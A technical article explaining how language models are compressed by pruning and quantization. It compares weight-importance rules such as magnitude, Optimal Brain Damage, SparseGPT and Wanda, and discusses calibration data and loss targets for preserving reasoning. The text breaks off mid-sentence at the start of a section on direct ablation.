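# Using mechanistic interpretability to decide which weights to keep when compressing a language model

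## Compression and the standard rules for choosing weights

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. The computer running the model must hold these weights in memory and multiply by them for every word of output. Model compression reduces the memory and computation a trained model needs while changing its behaviour as little as possible. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) calculates that a model with 175 billion weights takes at least 320 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, enough to fill five data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). Llama2-13B needs about 26 gigabytes, slightly more than the 24 on a high-end consumer GPU (Macko and Boža, 2025, *MACKO*). Compression is now an ordinary stage in releasing a model. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (Kinas, Ociepa and colleagues, 2026),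 which describes cutting a Polish model from 11.04 to 7.35 billion weights, calls compression indispensable and cites Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 as other releases that relied on it.

An engineer can compress a language model by removing weights or storing them with fewer bits. Both methods require choosing weights that can be changed without much harm to the model's performance. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal parts of a network produce which behaviour, offers one way to choose them. Several existing rules take less work to apply, so an interpretability-based method is worthwhile only if it chooses better than they do.

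### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The rest of the model consists mostly of linear layers, each of which multiplies a vector x by a matrix W to give a new vector y = Wx. Each entry W_ij is one weight, and it sets how strongly input j counts toward output i. Row i therefore holds all the weights that feed output i, and column j holds all the weights that multiply input j. Linear layers contain about 99% of a model's weights, according to *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

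A transformer is a stack of dozens of blocks, and "removing a layer" usually means removing one whole block. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three matrices of its own to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares queries with keys and takes a weighted average of the values. *Model Compression and Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key and softmax turns the comparison scores into weights that sum to one. In the MLP, one matrix expands the vector into a longer list of hidden units (the MLP neurons), a non-linear function acts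 on them, and another matrix shrinks the result back to the original length.

Each head and MLP adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and every later part takes its input from that sum. Any part can therefore influence any later part, even one many blocks away. The number of parts depends heavily on the chosen unit. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) count 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks in models of two to four billion weights, but 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons. Testing parts one at a time is feasible for a thousand heads, which would take an afternoon, but not for billions of weights.

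### Pruning, quantization and measuring the damage

Pruning sets weights to zero, and sparsity is the fraction of weights that are zero. Unstructured pruning zeroes individual weights anywhere in a matrix. Structured pruning removes whole heads, neurons or layers.

Quantization keeps every weight but rounds it to a coarser grid. In the standard scheme that Wang and colleagues describe, a weight r becomes the integer round(r/S) + Z, where S is the grid spacing and Z is the integer that represents zero. Subtracting Z from the integer and multiplying by S gives the rounded weight. With b bits the grid has 2ᵇ points, so weights between α and β have a spacing of S = (β − α)/(2ᵇ − 1). For example, with four bits and weights between −1 and 2, S is 3/15 = 0.2, Z is 5, and a weight of 0.47 becomes the integer 7, which converts back to 0.4. With eight bits, the same weight would convert back to about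 0.4706. Going from 32 bits to 4 shrinks a model to roughly an eighth of its size. A mixed-precision scheme uses extra bits for the weights where rounding error does the most harm.

The usual measure of damage from compression is perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token on ordinary text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens. Frantar and Alistarh report a perplexity of 8.35 for the uncompressed OPT-175B on Wikipedia text, and they prefer perplexity to task accuracy because it is more stable. Because perplexity averages over general text, it hardly changes when compression damages a skill that the text rarely requires, such as multi-digit arithmetic. Researchers therefore have to measure damage to a particular capability by accuracy or loss on held-out examples of it.

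Most pruning rules also need a calibration set, the examples run through the model to compute the scores. Frantar and Alistarh used 128 segments of 2,048 tokens each (about 262,000 tokens) from C4, a collection of web pages. Sun and colleagues used the same data so that their results would be comparable. Frantar and Alistarh chose generic text so that no task-specific data would influence the pruning. Generic text is a drawback for someone who wants to protect one capability, because a weight's score can change with the calibration set.

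Researchers can directly measure what a part of a model contributes by ablating it, which means replacing its output with an uninformative value and measuring the change. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with the part's average output over a reference set of examples. Li and Janson (2024) explain in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that ablation has two effects. It deletes what the part computed about the current input, which is the effect researchers want to measure, but the substitute value can also disrupt later parts, an effect they call spoofing. This happens when the value resembles the signal for a different input or is unlike anything the later parts received in training. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small on a simple task, choosing the correct one of two names, and searched for the constant that increased the loss least. For the median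 attention head or MLP block, that constant caused only 11.1% of the extra loss caused by zero ablation and 33.0% of that caused by mean ablation. Most of the extra loss from zero ablating a typical part was therefore due to spoofing.

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that under zero ablation, a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well. Compression does, however, give a reason to use zero ablation, because pruning a head sets its output to zero unless the engineer also adds the head's average output back as a constant.

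A circuit is a subset of a model's parts that is enough to produce a given behaviour. Li and Subramani note that researchers usually test a circuit in two ways, by removing it to see whether the behaviour fails and by removing everything else to see whether the behaviour survives. Compression depends on the second test, because the engineer would remove everything outside the circuit.

### The choice as an optimisation problem

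Given a budget of k weights and a capability with loss L, the task is to choose a mask m, a list of ones for the weights to keep and zeros for the rest. The mask must have at most k ones and make L(m ⊙ w) as small as possible, where w is the list of weights and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Trying every mask is impractical, since even a unit with 20 weights has 184,756 masks that keep ten of them. Frantar and Alistarh point out that, within a single layer, choosing the mask and the best values for the remaining weights together is still NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general.

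Practical methods give each weight an importance score and delete the lowest-scoring weights. This assumes that the scores still hold when many weights are removed together. Each score estimates the effect of removing one weight from an otherwise intact model, but these methods remove millions. If two weights do the same job, each can score low because the other is still present, so the method may delete both.

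### Magnitude

The oldest rule scores a weight by its absolute value, |w|, and needs no data. The reasoning is that a small weight adds little to the output. Kinas and colleagues describe its classic use on image-recognition networks, in which engineers trained a network, deleted the smallest weights and trained it again, compressing AlexNet by a factor of 9 and VGG-16 by a factor of 13 without losing accuracy. Fully retraining a large language model costs too much to be routine, so the rule is usually applied without that step.

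The formula contains only the weight, with no term for the size of the incoming signal or the effect on the output. Its results also depend on arbitrary scaling. In the gated MLPs of many current models, multiplying the weights that linearly feed a neuron by ten and dividing the weights that carry its output by ten leaves the model's function exactly the same, but magnitude pruning would choose different weights. *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, which introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, warned early on that small weights can be necessary for low error.

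### Optimal Brain Damage

Around 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed defining a weight's importance as the change in the training loss when one deletes it. Measuring this by deleting each weight in turn was too laborious even for their network of about 2,600 weights, so they estimated it from a Taylor series. If each weight wᵢ changes by a small amount δᵢ, the loss E changes by approximately

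ΔE ≈ Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ Hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ (over pairs i ≠ j),

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to wᵢ and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of its curvatures. Three simplifications follow. Training has converged, so the slopes are zero and the first sum disappears. The loss is close to quadratic, so higher-order terms are negligible. The cross terms between different weights are negligible too. Deleting a weight means δ = −w, which leaves the score ½·H·w², with H now the weight's own curvature. Computing those curvatures takes about as much work as computing a gradient.

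Unlike magnitude, the score depends on the final loss, so a large weight can score low if the loss is flat in that weight's direction. But the score's simplifications may not hold. A model that has converged on its training data may not have converged on the loss for one chosen capability, and there the slope may matter more than the curvature. LLM-Pruner, a method for removing groups of weights from language models, uses the slope to score them. Kinas and colleagues give its score for a group as the absolute value of the sum of w·∂L/∂w over the group.

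Dropping the cross terms means assuming that the harm from deleting many weights is the sum of the harms from deleting each one separately. Le Cun and colleagues checked this on a network that recognised handwritten digits. Deleting weights in order of their score raised the loss much less than deleting them in order of magnitude. The sum of the scores also predicted the actual loss well for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the weights. After that, the actual loss rose above the prediction, partly because the neglected interactions grew with the number of deletions and partly because the later deletions involved larger weights, for which the quadratic approximation fails. The network was tiny by present standards, and the 30% mark has no special meaning for a transformer, but the formula implies that the interaction terms grow with every further deletion in a network of any size.

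### SparseGPT and compensating updates

Optimal Brain Surgeon restored the cross terms and used them to repair the damage. When it deletes weight m, it shifts all the remaining weights by

δ = −(w_m / [H⁻¹]_mm) · (column m of H⁻¹),

and scores the deletion by the error that is left, w_m²/[H⁻¹]_mm. Suppose that a unit computes x₁ + x₂, that each input has an average square of 1, and that the average of their product is 0.9, so that they mostly rise and fall together. Deleting x₁ and doing nothing else gives an average squared error of 1. The update raises the weight on x₂ from 1 to 1.9, and the error drops to 0.19.

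Frantar and Alistarh made this affordable for models with more than a hundred billion weights. They gave up the loss of the whole model as the objective and asked only that each layer reproduce its own former output on the calibration set. For a layer with weights W and calibration inputs X, SparseGPT looks for a mask M and new weights Ŵ that make

‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²

as small as possible. The curvature matrix for this objective is simply XXᵀ, the products of the inputs with one another, and the update formula is exact for it because the objective is quadratic.

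The remaining obstacle was the amount of computation. Each row of the matrix loses different weights, so exact compensation requires a separate matrix inversion for each row. SparseGPT works through the columns from left to right and adjusts only the weights further right to compensate for each deletion, which lets all rows share one sequence of inverses. This compensates slightly less well than the exact method but reduces the computation by a factor equal to the model's width, which is in the thousands for large models. The algorithm chooses which weights to delete in blocks of 128 columns, taking into account the updates it has already made. Pruning a 175-billion-weight model takes about four hours on one GPU. GPTQ, a well-known quantization method, works through the columns in the same way.

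SparseGPT thus accounts for joint effects, but only among the weights that feed a single output. The SparseGPT paper calls the method "entirely local" because it uses no gradient from the model's final output. The method therefore penalizes an error in a layer's output equally whether later layers amplify it or discard it.

### Wanda

Sun and colleagues simplified further. Wanda scores each weight by its absolute value times the norm of the input it multiplies:

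S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖x_j‖,

where ‖x_j‖ is the square root of the summed squares of input j over all calibration tokens. Their motive was an odd property of large language models. Once a model passes roughly six billion weights, a few positions in its internal vectors carry values about 100 times larger than the rest, and the model predicts much worse without them. A small weight on such an input can matter more than a large weight elsewhere.

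Wanda's rule is closely related to SparseGPT's. Ignoring the products between different inputs, and so keeping only the diagonal of XXᵀ, reduces SparseGPT's score to (|W_ij|·‖x_j‖)². This is the square of Wanda's score, so it ranks the weights identically. Wanda drops both the cross terms and SparseGPT's compensating updates, which makes it much faster. Scoring LLaMA-7B took 0.54 seconds with Wanda and 203.1 seconds with SparseGPT, not counting the pass through the calibration data that both methods need. At 50% sparsity, models pruned with Wanda performed about as well as those pruned with SparseGPT and far better than those pruned by magnitude.

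Wanda ranks weights only within their own output row, so at 50% sparsity every output loses half of its incoming weights. Sun and colleagues found that this works better in language models than ranking across a whole layer, even when weights are scored by magnitude alone, though they saw no such benefit in image classifiers. Grouping by row also lets the input norms affect the ranking. If Wanda ranked weights within columns instead, every weight in a group would share the same input norm, and Wanda would delete the same weights as magnitude pruning within columns.

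### A two-weight example

Suppose a unit computes 2·x₁ + 0.5·x₂, the norms of x₁ and x₂ over the calibration set are 0.1 and 4, and one weight must be removed. Magnitude pruning keeps the weight of 2 because it is larger. Wanda scores each weight by its magnitude times the norm of its input, which gives 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 and 0.5 × 4 = 2, so it keeps the weight of 0.5.

Wanda's choice to delete the weight of 2 better preserves the unit's output. It changes that output by a norm of 0.2 over the calibration set, while deleting the weight of 0.5 would change it by 2.0. SparseGPT would make the same choice if the two inputs were uncorrelated, because the squared errors would be 0.04 and 4.

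Now suppose that nothing downstream uses the unit, because every weight that would carry its output onward is zero. The best choice is then to delete both of its input weights and keep more weights elsewhere. Magnitude still scores the two weights 2 and 0.5, and Wanda still scores them 0.2 and 2. Because Wanda ranks weights within each row, it also keeps one of these two while deleting half the weights of some other unit that the capability depends on. Optimal Brain Damage would score both weights at zero, since changing them doesn't affect the loss.

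The derivation by Le Cun and colleagues shows more exactly what Wanda leaves out. For a weight that connects input j to unit i, they write the curvature H as the curvature of the loss with respect to the unit's total input, multiplied by x_j². The score ½·H·w² is then roughly Wanda's score squared, times a factor for how much the loss responds to unit i. If that response does not vary systematically with the size of the inputs, all the weights in a row share the same factor, and Wanda ranks them in the same order as Optimal Brain Damage. Wanda mainly lacks a way to compare one row with another. It also misses cases in which an input is large on exactly the tokens where the unit matters.

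A completely unused unit is rare in a trained model. A more plausible case is a unit that matters for translation but hardly at all for arithmetic, which is nearly unused for someone who wants to keep only arithmetic. Replacing the web text with arithmetic problems would change the input norms, but they still would not measure how much the unit affects the model's output. The argument for scores based on gradients or ablations is that they do measure this effect. That argument does not establish how large the gain is in practice. Gradients take more compute than input norms, and an estimate from a few examples can be noisy enough to cancel the advantage.

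### Why zeros save storage more readily than time

Setting half the weights to zero saves less than half the memory, because the file must also record where the remaining weights belong. Macko and Boža compare formats by the space they take relative to the original matrix. If a share d of the weights is non-zero and each weight takes b bits, a format that stores a 16-bit column number with each non-zero weight takes d·(16 + b)/b of the original space. At 50% sparsity with 16-bit weights, that equals 1, so pruning saves no memory. A bitmask, which uses one bit per original position to mark whether the weight there is zero, takes d + 1/b. Their own format uses four bits to record the gap between neighbouring non-zero weights.

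| Format, at 50% sparsity and 16-bit weights | Space relative to the full matrix |
|---|---|
| 32-bit column numbers | 1.50 |
| 16-bit column numbers | 1.00 |
| 4-bit gaps (Macko and Boža) | about 0.63 |
| Bitmask | 0.56 |
| 2:4 pattern | 0.56 |

Recording which weights were pruned takes up a larger share of storage once the remaining weights are quantized. If half of a model's 4-bit weights are pruned, the rest take an average of 2 bits per original weight, and a bitmask marking their positions adds 1 bit. The total is 3 bits, the same as quantizing every weight to 3 bits and pruning none.

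Time is harder to save, because GPUs get their speed from tensor cores, circuits that multiply regular blocks of numbers. When zeros are scattered through a matrix, the chip either multiplies by them anyway or spends time working out where the other numbers go. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, described the gain in speed from such unstructured sparsity as negligible and sometimes negative, even with 95% of the weights removed.

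Sparse matrices can now speed up one kind of work, which is generating text for a single user. The model then multiplies each matrix by one vector at a time. Macko and Boža estimate that this takes about one arithmetic operation per byte fetched from memory, on a GPU that could perform 80 in the same time. The processor mostly waits for data, so a smaller matrix is also faster, provided that unpacking it is quick. On consumer GPUs at 50% sparsity, they measured speedups of 1.2 to 1.5 times. Data-centre chips have faster memory and usually serve many users together, so the processor has less idle time in which to unpack the matrix. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models*, found that earlier programs for multiplying sparse matrices ran slower than ordinary multiplication on NVIDIA's H100 at around 50% sparsity. Their own program was faster than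 ordinary multiplication while the model generated text, but slower while it read a long prompt, when arithmetic is the bottleneck. It cut peak memory for the 30-billion-weight OPT-30B by only 21.4%.

The 2:4 format allows some freedom in where zeros fall while keeping the layout regular enough for hardware to process efficiently. At least two of every four consecutive weights must be zero. The file stores two values per group plus a 2-bit position for each, so four 16-bit weights shrink from 64 bits to 36. Since every group has the same size, the chip can easily locate the next one, and NVIDIA's tensor cores since the Ampere generation can skip the zeros and do up to twice as many multiplications per second. Gains in practice are smaller. Sun and colleagues measured speedups of about 1.6 times on individual layers of LLaMA-65B and 1.24 times for LLaMA-7B end to end, where the running time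 includes work other than these multiplications.

The pattern overrides the importance scores. A group with three valuable weights must lose one of them, and a group with none may still keep two. To reduce this effect, Mishra and colleagues reorder the columns before pruning so that large weights are spread more evenly over the groups, then repeat the entire training run with the pruned weights held at zero. Most people who compress a large language model can't repeat its training run.

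Such complications help explain why Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, judge the potential of sparsity in production systems to be largely untapped. Structured pruning avoids the problem of formats, because removing whole heads or neurons leaves a model with smaller matrices, which any hardware runs faster. Kinas and colleagues report up to 50% faster inference for their Polish model, with about 90% of the original performance after extensive further training. But the decisions are coarser, because a head's weights must be kept or removed together. Scores for single weights do not carry over directly, so methods at this level use other easily computed measures, such as the average size of a neuron's activation or, for whole layers, the cosine similarity between a layer's input and its output.

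## Stating the capability: which examples and which tokens to score

Apart from magnitude, every score described so far depends on data. An engineer who wants to keep one capability therefore has to state it in a form that a program can use. That means choosing example texts and, for scores based on a loss, the tokens in those texts that the model has to predict well. For a set of examples D and a set T of scored tokens in each example, the loss is

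L = average over D of −(1/|T|) Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens), summed over the tokens t in T.

If L can stay low after the model has lost the capability, even a score that perfectly predicts the rise in L will protect the wrong parts.

Many of the experiments below use GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems. Models usually solve these by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. A calibration text can therefore contain the problem, the reasoning and the answer, and the engineer has to decide which of these to score.

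### Task examples and general text

In *Task-Circuit Quantization*, Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of examples matters for quantization. They quantized Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GPTQ, calibrating on either C4 web text or the same number of tokens from the task itself. They compared the two on GSM8K, where the task text included worked solutions, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

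| Bits per weight | GSM8K accuracy, GSM8K calibration | GSM8K accuracy, C4 calibration | MMLU accuracy, MMLU calibration | MMLU accuracy, C4 calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9% | 2.0% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| 3 | 52.0% | 17.5% | 56.3% | 45.7% |
| 4 | 65.0% | 62.6% | 63.0% | 62.3% |
| 8 | 72.6% | 72.5% | 66.6% | 66.5% |

The unquantized model scored 73.5% on GSM8K and 66.5% on MMLU. At 3 bits, calibrating on GSM8K instead of C4 tripled accuracy on GSM8K. At 4 bits the gap was 2.4 points, and at 2 bits the model failed either way (guessing gives 25% on MMLU). The choice of calibration examples mattered most at 3 bits, where compression did serious damage but had not destroyed the capability.

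In this experiment, the calibration text only affected how GPTQ offset each rounding error by adjusting the weights it had not yet rounded. It did not affect which weights were kept, because GPTQ stores every weight with the same number of bits. A method that also uses the examples to choose which weights to keep depends on them for both the choice and the adjustment.

Calibrating on questions from a neighbouring subject helped somewhat. On the humanities part of MMLU, the 3-bit GPTQ model scored 51.2% after calibration on humanities questions, 44.9% after science and engineering questions, and 41.7% after Wikipedia text. The science and engineering questions share the humanities questions' format but not their content, so some of the benefit probably comes from matching the format.

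The choice of calibration set can make little difference under mild compression. *Frequency Matters* (2026) reports the GSM8K accuracy of a model pruned to 25% sparsity using Wanda with each of ten calibration sets, which covered five kinds of text. Accuracy ranged from 74.4% to 76.9%, compared with 78.1% before pruning, and maths text did slightly worse than general text. An engineer who tests calibration sets only at low sparsity could wrongly conclude that the choice doesn't matter.

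### Calibrating for a language

In *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether calibrating on text in a given language best preserves a model's ability in that language. They pruned multilingual models from the Llama 3 and Aya 23 families to 50% sparsity with Wanda and SparseGPT, calibrating on each of seven languages in turn. Calibrating on the test language consistently gave the lowest perplexity, but it did not reliably give the best accuracy on questions about reading, knowledge and reasoning.

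When Aya 23 8B was pruned with SparseGPT, calibrating on Chinese instead of English reduced its perplexity on Chinese text from 30.6 to 21.6, compared with 14.5 before pruning. But this did not improve its accuracy on Chinese reading-comprehension questions, which was 71.9% with Chinese calibration and 72.9% with English, compared with 81.6% before pruning. Llama 3 8B showed larger differences, but these are hard to interpret. The unpruned model answered only 42.1% of the English reading questions correctly, while one pruned version answered 69.1% correctly, so the test may partly measure whether a model gives its answer in the expected form.

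Across all the question sets, examples in the target language beat the alternatives in 66.8% of comparisons, though the confidence intervals overlapped heavily. The target language is therefore a sensible default, but it won't always do best. Kurz and colleagues saw the same pattern when they quantized Llama 3 8B to 4 and 8 bits with GPTQ.

To explain the mismatch, they split the model's internal vectors into a part that varies with the language and a part that all languages share. Calibrating on the target language reduced the pruning error in the language-specific part, but the error in the shared part was about the same whichever language they used for calibration. If the shared part holds most of the knowledge and reasoning, that would explain why accuracy did not follow perplexity. This evidence is correlational because it comes from comparing the vectors before and after pruning.

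They also looked for language-specific neurons. For each MLP neuron, they measured how often it was active in each language, scaled these frequencies to sum to one, and computed the entropy −Σ p log p. The entropy is 0 for a neuron active only on German text and log 7, or about 1.95, for one equally active in all seven languages. After pruning with German calibration text, the low-entropy neurons changed most in how often they were active, although the average size of their output hardly changed. These neurons are active rarely but strongly. Wanda and SparseGPT rely on summed squares, which can be the same for such a neuron as for one that is active often but weakly. Matching the language of the calibration text does not remove this limitation.

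### Calibrating on the model's own reasoning

Developers train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, to write a long chain of thought before they answer, so most of the tokens these models process in use are ones they have just written. In *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the calibration text should include this writing. They pruned models with SparseGPT, calibrating on a million tokens of C4, of maths problems alone, or of the same problems followed by up to 8,192 tokens of the unpruned model's output. The generated text is much longer than the problems, so it accounts for most of the error SparseGPT minimizes.

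The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder maths problems, at 50% sparsity.

| Model | Unpruned | C4 | Problems only | Problems and own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.2% | 35.6% | 49.6% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 93.6% | 74.4% | 81.2% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 94.1% | 87.8% | 88.0% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.2% | 56.4% | 47.0% | 86.2% |

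As with quantization, the gaps shrink under milder compression. At 20% sparsity, the 1.5B model scored between 82.2% and 84.0% with all three calibration sets. On held-out problems, the 7B model calibrated on problems alone stayed slightly closer to the original model on the problem's tokens, but the version calibrated on its own reasoning stayed closer on the solution's tokens, which make up nearly all of the total.

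Lucas and colleagues also pruned the 7B model using reasoning written by the 14B model. Accuracy at 50% sparsity was 87.6%, compared with 90.0% when they used the 7B model's own reasoning. With 500 test problems, each figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so this difference could be due to chance. Both results are far above the 74.4% from calibrating on C4. Calibrating on reasoning seems to matter more than which of these two closely related models wrote it.

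Calibrating on the model's own reasoning does not beat C4 with every pruning rule. In *OBC-Prune*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) used Wanda to prune the same 7B model to 40% sparsity. The model scored 63.4% on MATH-500 when they calibrated on its own reasoning and 70.2% when they calibrated on C4. An earlier method that filters the model's solutions by difficulty and length reached 77.5%, and their own method reached 86.2%. Their method uses only problems that the model solved on some attempts and failed on others, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each.

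Nguyen and colleagues then weight the tokens by causal importance. For each sentence of a solution, they block later tokens from attending to it and measure how much the model's predictions change. A softmax turns these effects into scores that sum to one over the solution. A token whose sentence has score e gets weight 1 + 2e in a correct solution and 1 − 0.5e in an incorrect one. If a solution had 100 equally influential sentences, each token's weight would be 1.02 if the solution were correct and 0.995 if it were incorrect. The weighting therefore has little effect unless a few sentences dominate. Accuracy was also stable when Nguyen and colleagues varied the constants, so the choice of problems and solutions may explain more of the gain than the causal scores do.

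A reasoning model also has to finish its answer, which accuracy alone doesn't measure. At 50% sparsity, Lucas and colleagues' C4-calibrated 7B model took 135 minutes to complete MATH-500, compared with 23 minutes for the unpruned model, because it wrote much longer solutions. Calibrating on the model's own reasoning cut the time to 35 minutes. In *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), a 1.5B model pruned to 60% sparsity never finished reasoning in 72% of its outputs on the harder MATH-500 problems, and finished with a wrong answer in only 8%. Quantization can cause the same problem. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026), switching the calibration text from Wikipedia to the model's own maths reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 65% and cut the average chain of thought from 30,000 tokens to 12,000.

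### Choosing the scoring target

Wanda and SparseGPT use the calibration text only as input. Scores based on gradients or ablation also require choosing which tokens' loss to measure. For a model that answers questions, the final answer seems the obvious choice, because it is what the user wants and what a benchmark checks.

Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, a single-author paper unrelated to NVIDIA's work on the 2:4 format, tested that choice on GSM8K. The experiment used two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that they learned from its outputs, and two ordinary instruction-following models from the Qwen2.5 family. Each pair had one model of 1.5 billion weights and one of 7 billion. Mishra scored every attention head by mean ablation on 128 correctly solved problems, recording how much the loss rose on one of three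 targets:

- the answer tokens, with the chain of thought still in the context
- the chain-of-thought tokens themselves
- the answer tokens, with the chain of thought deleted from the context

With the chain of thought in the context, the loss on the answer was between 0.00009 and 0.0036 in all four models, which corresponds to a probability of at least 99.6% on the correct token. Deleting the chain of thought raised the loss by 1.24 to 1.65. A chain of thought usually states the answer before it ends, so the model only has to copy it. Removing a head that matters for the reasoning may then not change the loss at all. In the two distilled models, a single head held at least 96% of the total importance, which left almost no basis for ranking the others.

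Mishra then removed the lowest-scoring heads, about 12 to 15% of the total, which was enough to halve accuracy when the scores came from the chain of thought. In the 1.5B models, removing the same number of heads by the answer-token scores lowered accuracy by a further 27.6 points in the distilled model (95% confidence interval 18.8 to 37.3) and 32.2 points in the ordinary one (26.4 to 38.6). This additional loss appeared in all five seeds, each with a fresh draw of calibration problems. With the answer-token scores, only 56 to 64% of the outputs gave an answer in a recognizable format, compared with over 97% with the chain-of-thought scores.

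The 7B results are too uncertain to distinguish a large drop from none. With three seeds, the drop was 20.5 points in the ordinary model (interval −7.4 to 38.4) and −1.1 points in the distilled model (interval −18.6 to 21.2). The distilled model's individual seeds gave −7.2, 22.8 and −18.8.

The near-zero loss cannot fully explain the 1.5B results. Deleting the chain of thought makes the answer hard to predict, so the loss on that target is substantial, yet that target also did worse than the chain-of-thought target, by 27.6 and 35.9 points. The more basic fault seems to be that neither answer target measures whether the model can write the intermediate steps, which it must do at test time. Checking that the loss is well above zero will not catch this fault.

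Mishra found no published method that uses the answer target, but describes it as a plausible choice that engineers should avoid. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, Sheth, Lin and colleagues score heads on the target text paired with each problem, not on an answer that follows the model's own reasoning. The large drops in performance were measured on one benchmark, with two small models and a limit of 1,024 output tokens, so their size may differ in other settings.

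Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025) independently chose a similar target in *Think Before You Prune*. They use gradient scores to remove whole heads and MLP neurons from Qwen3-8B, and compute the loss only on tokens the model generated, excluding the problem. Restricting the loss this way and replacing the dataset's written solutions with the model's own raised GSM8K accuracy at 40% sparsity from 14.4% to 65.1%. They made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Text that represents the original model's reasoning well can become a poor match after heavy pruning. Generating new solutions with the partly pruned model as pruning continued raised accuracy further, to 81.3%.

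### Separating reasoning from general ability

A head that scores highly on reasoning tokens may be one the model needs for any text. To measure reasoning-specific importance, an engineer might take a part's effect on reasoning and subtract its effect on matched text without reasoning. Suppose removing part A raises the loss by 0.50 on reasoning and 0.45 on the matched text, while removing part B raises it by 0.10 on reasoning and 0 on the matched text. A then scores 0.05 and B scores 0.10, so B ranks higher even though removing A raises the loss on reasoning five times as much.

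Mishra found that this subtraction did not give a useful ranking of heads. The reasoning-specific ranking differed from the raw-importance ranking about as much as two reasoning-specific rankings, each computed on half of the calibration data, differed from each other. The difference between the reasoning-specific and raw-importance rankings could therefore be noise.

The comparison was more direct for MLP neurons, which Mishra ablated in groups because single-neuron effects were too small to measure. The table shows how much the loss rose after ablating the neurons that each score ranked highest.

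| Share of neurons ablated | Highest raw importance | Highest reasoning-specific importance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 5% | 1.31 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 1.68 | 1.47 |

Random groups raised the loss by only 0.007 to 0.085, so the reasoning-specific score does pick out neurons that matter. But it misses more important neurons that the model also uses on other text, so an engineer who used it to choose which neurons to protect would leave those out.

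Mishra measured only the damage to reasoning, so we can't tell from these figures whether other tasks also need the reasoning-specific neurons. In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) measured the damage to both maths and other tasks in five models of one to eight billion weights. They computed Wanda's score on maths problems and again on general language tasks, took the highest-scoring weights for maths, and excluded any that also scored highly on the general tasks. Setting the remaining weights to zero left the models unable to solve GSM8K problems, while accuracy on reading comprehension and general knowledge fell only about as much as it did after removing the same number of random weights. Without the exclusion step, accuracy on the other tasks collapsed too. They tried eight thresholds for each comparison and reported the best one, which tends to make the separation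 look cleaner, but the contrast is large.

These results are compatible because a model can have weights that matter for maths but mostly not for other tasks, and still depend on shared weights to do maths. Christ and colleagues show that deleting the maths-specific weights is enough to remove the skill. Compression requires keeping everything the skill depends on, including the shared weights, so raw importance is the better guide. Subtracting a baseline makes sense for deleting a skill while leaving the rest of the model intact.

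### Writing the capability down

The following steps turn a general aim, such as keeping a model's ability to do arithmetic, into a statement precise enough to test and to compute scores from.

1. Name the task, the language and the prompt format, and set test problems aside before collecting any calibration text.
2. Set a required accuracy and a limit on output length, and count unfinished answers as wrong. For arithmetic, the requirement might be to solve at least 95% as many held-out GSM8K problems as the original model, using no more than 2,000 tokens on each.
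3. List any other abilities the compressed model must keep and give each one its own test. Include examples of them in the calibration set.
4. Have the uncompressed model solve problems from the training data, and keep its correct solutions as calibration text. Prepare a C4 set of the same size, and compare the two at the sparsity or number of bits intended for release.
5. For scores that need a loss, use the tokens of the generated reasoning as the target and leave out the problem. If the task has no written reasoning, score the answer and check that its average loss is well above zero.
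6. Compute the scores on two separate draws of examples. If the rankings disagree, add examples or score larger parts before removing anything.

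## Computing causal and attribution scores

Once an engineer has chosen the examples and the tokens to score, a program can compute the loss L. The engineer then needs to know how much L would rise without a given part of the model. Running the model without that part gives the exact increase but takes a separate run for every part. Faster methods estimate the effects of all parts from a few runs, but they are less accurate.

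We can compare how much computation the scores require using a calibration set of 128 examples and a model with the same dimensions as the 1.5-billion-weight models that Mishra tested. The model has 28 blocks, each with 12 attention heads and 8,960 MLP neurons, for a total of 336 heads and 250,880 neurons.

### Direct ablation

If c is a part's output, its ablation effect is

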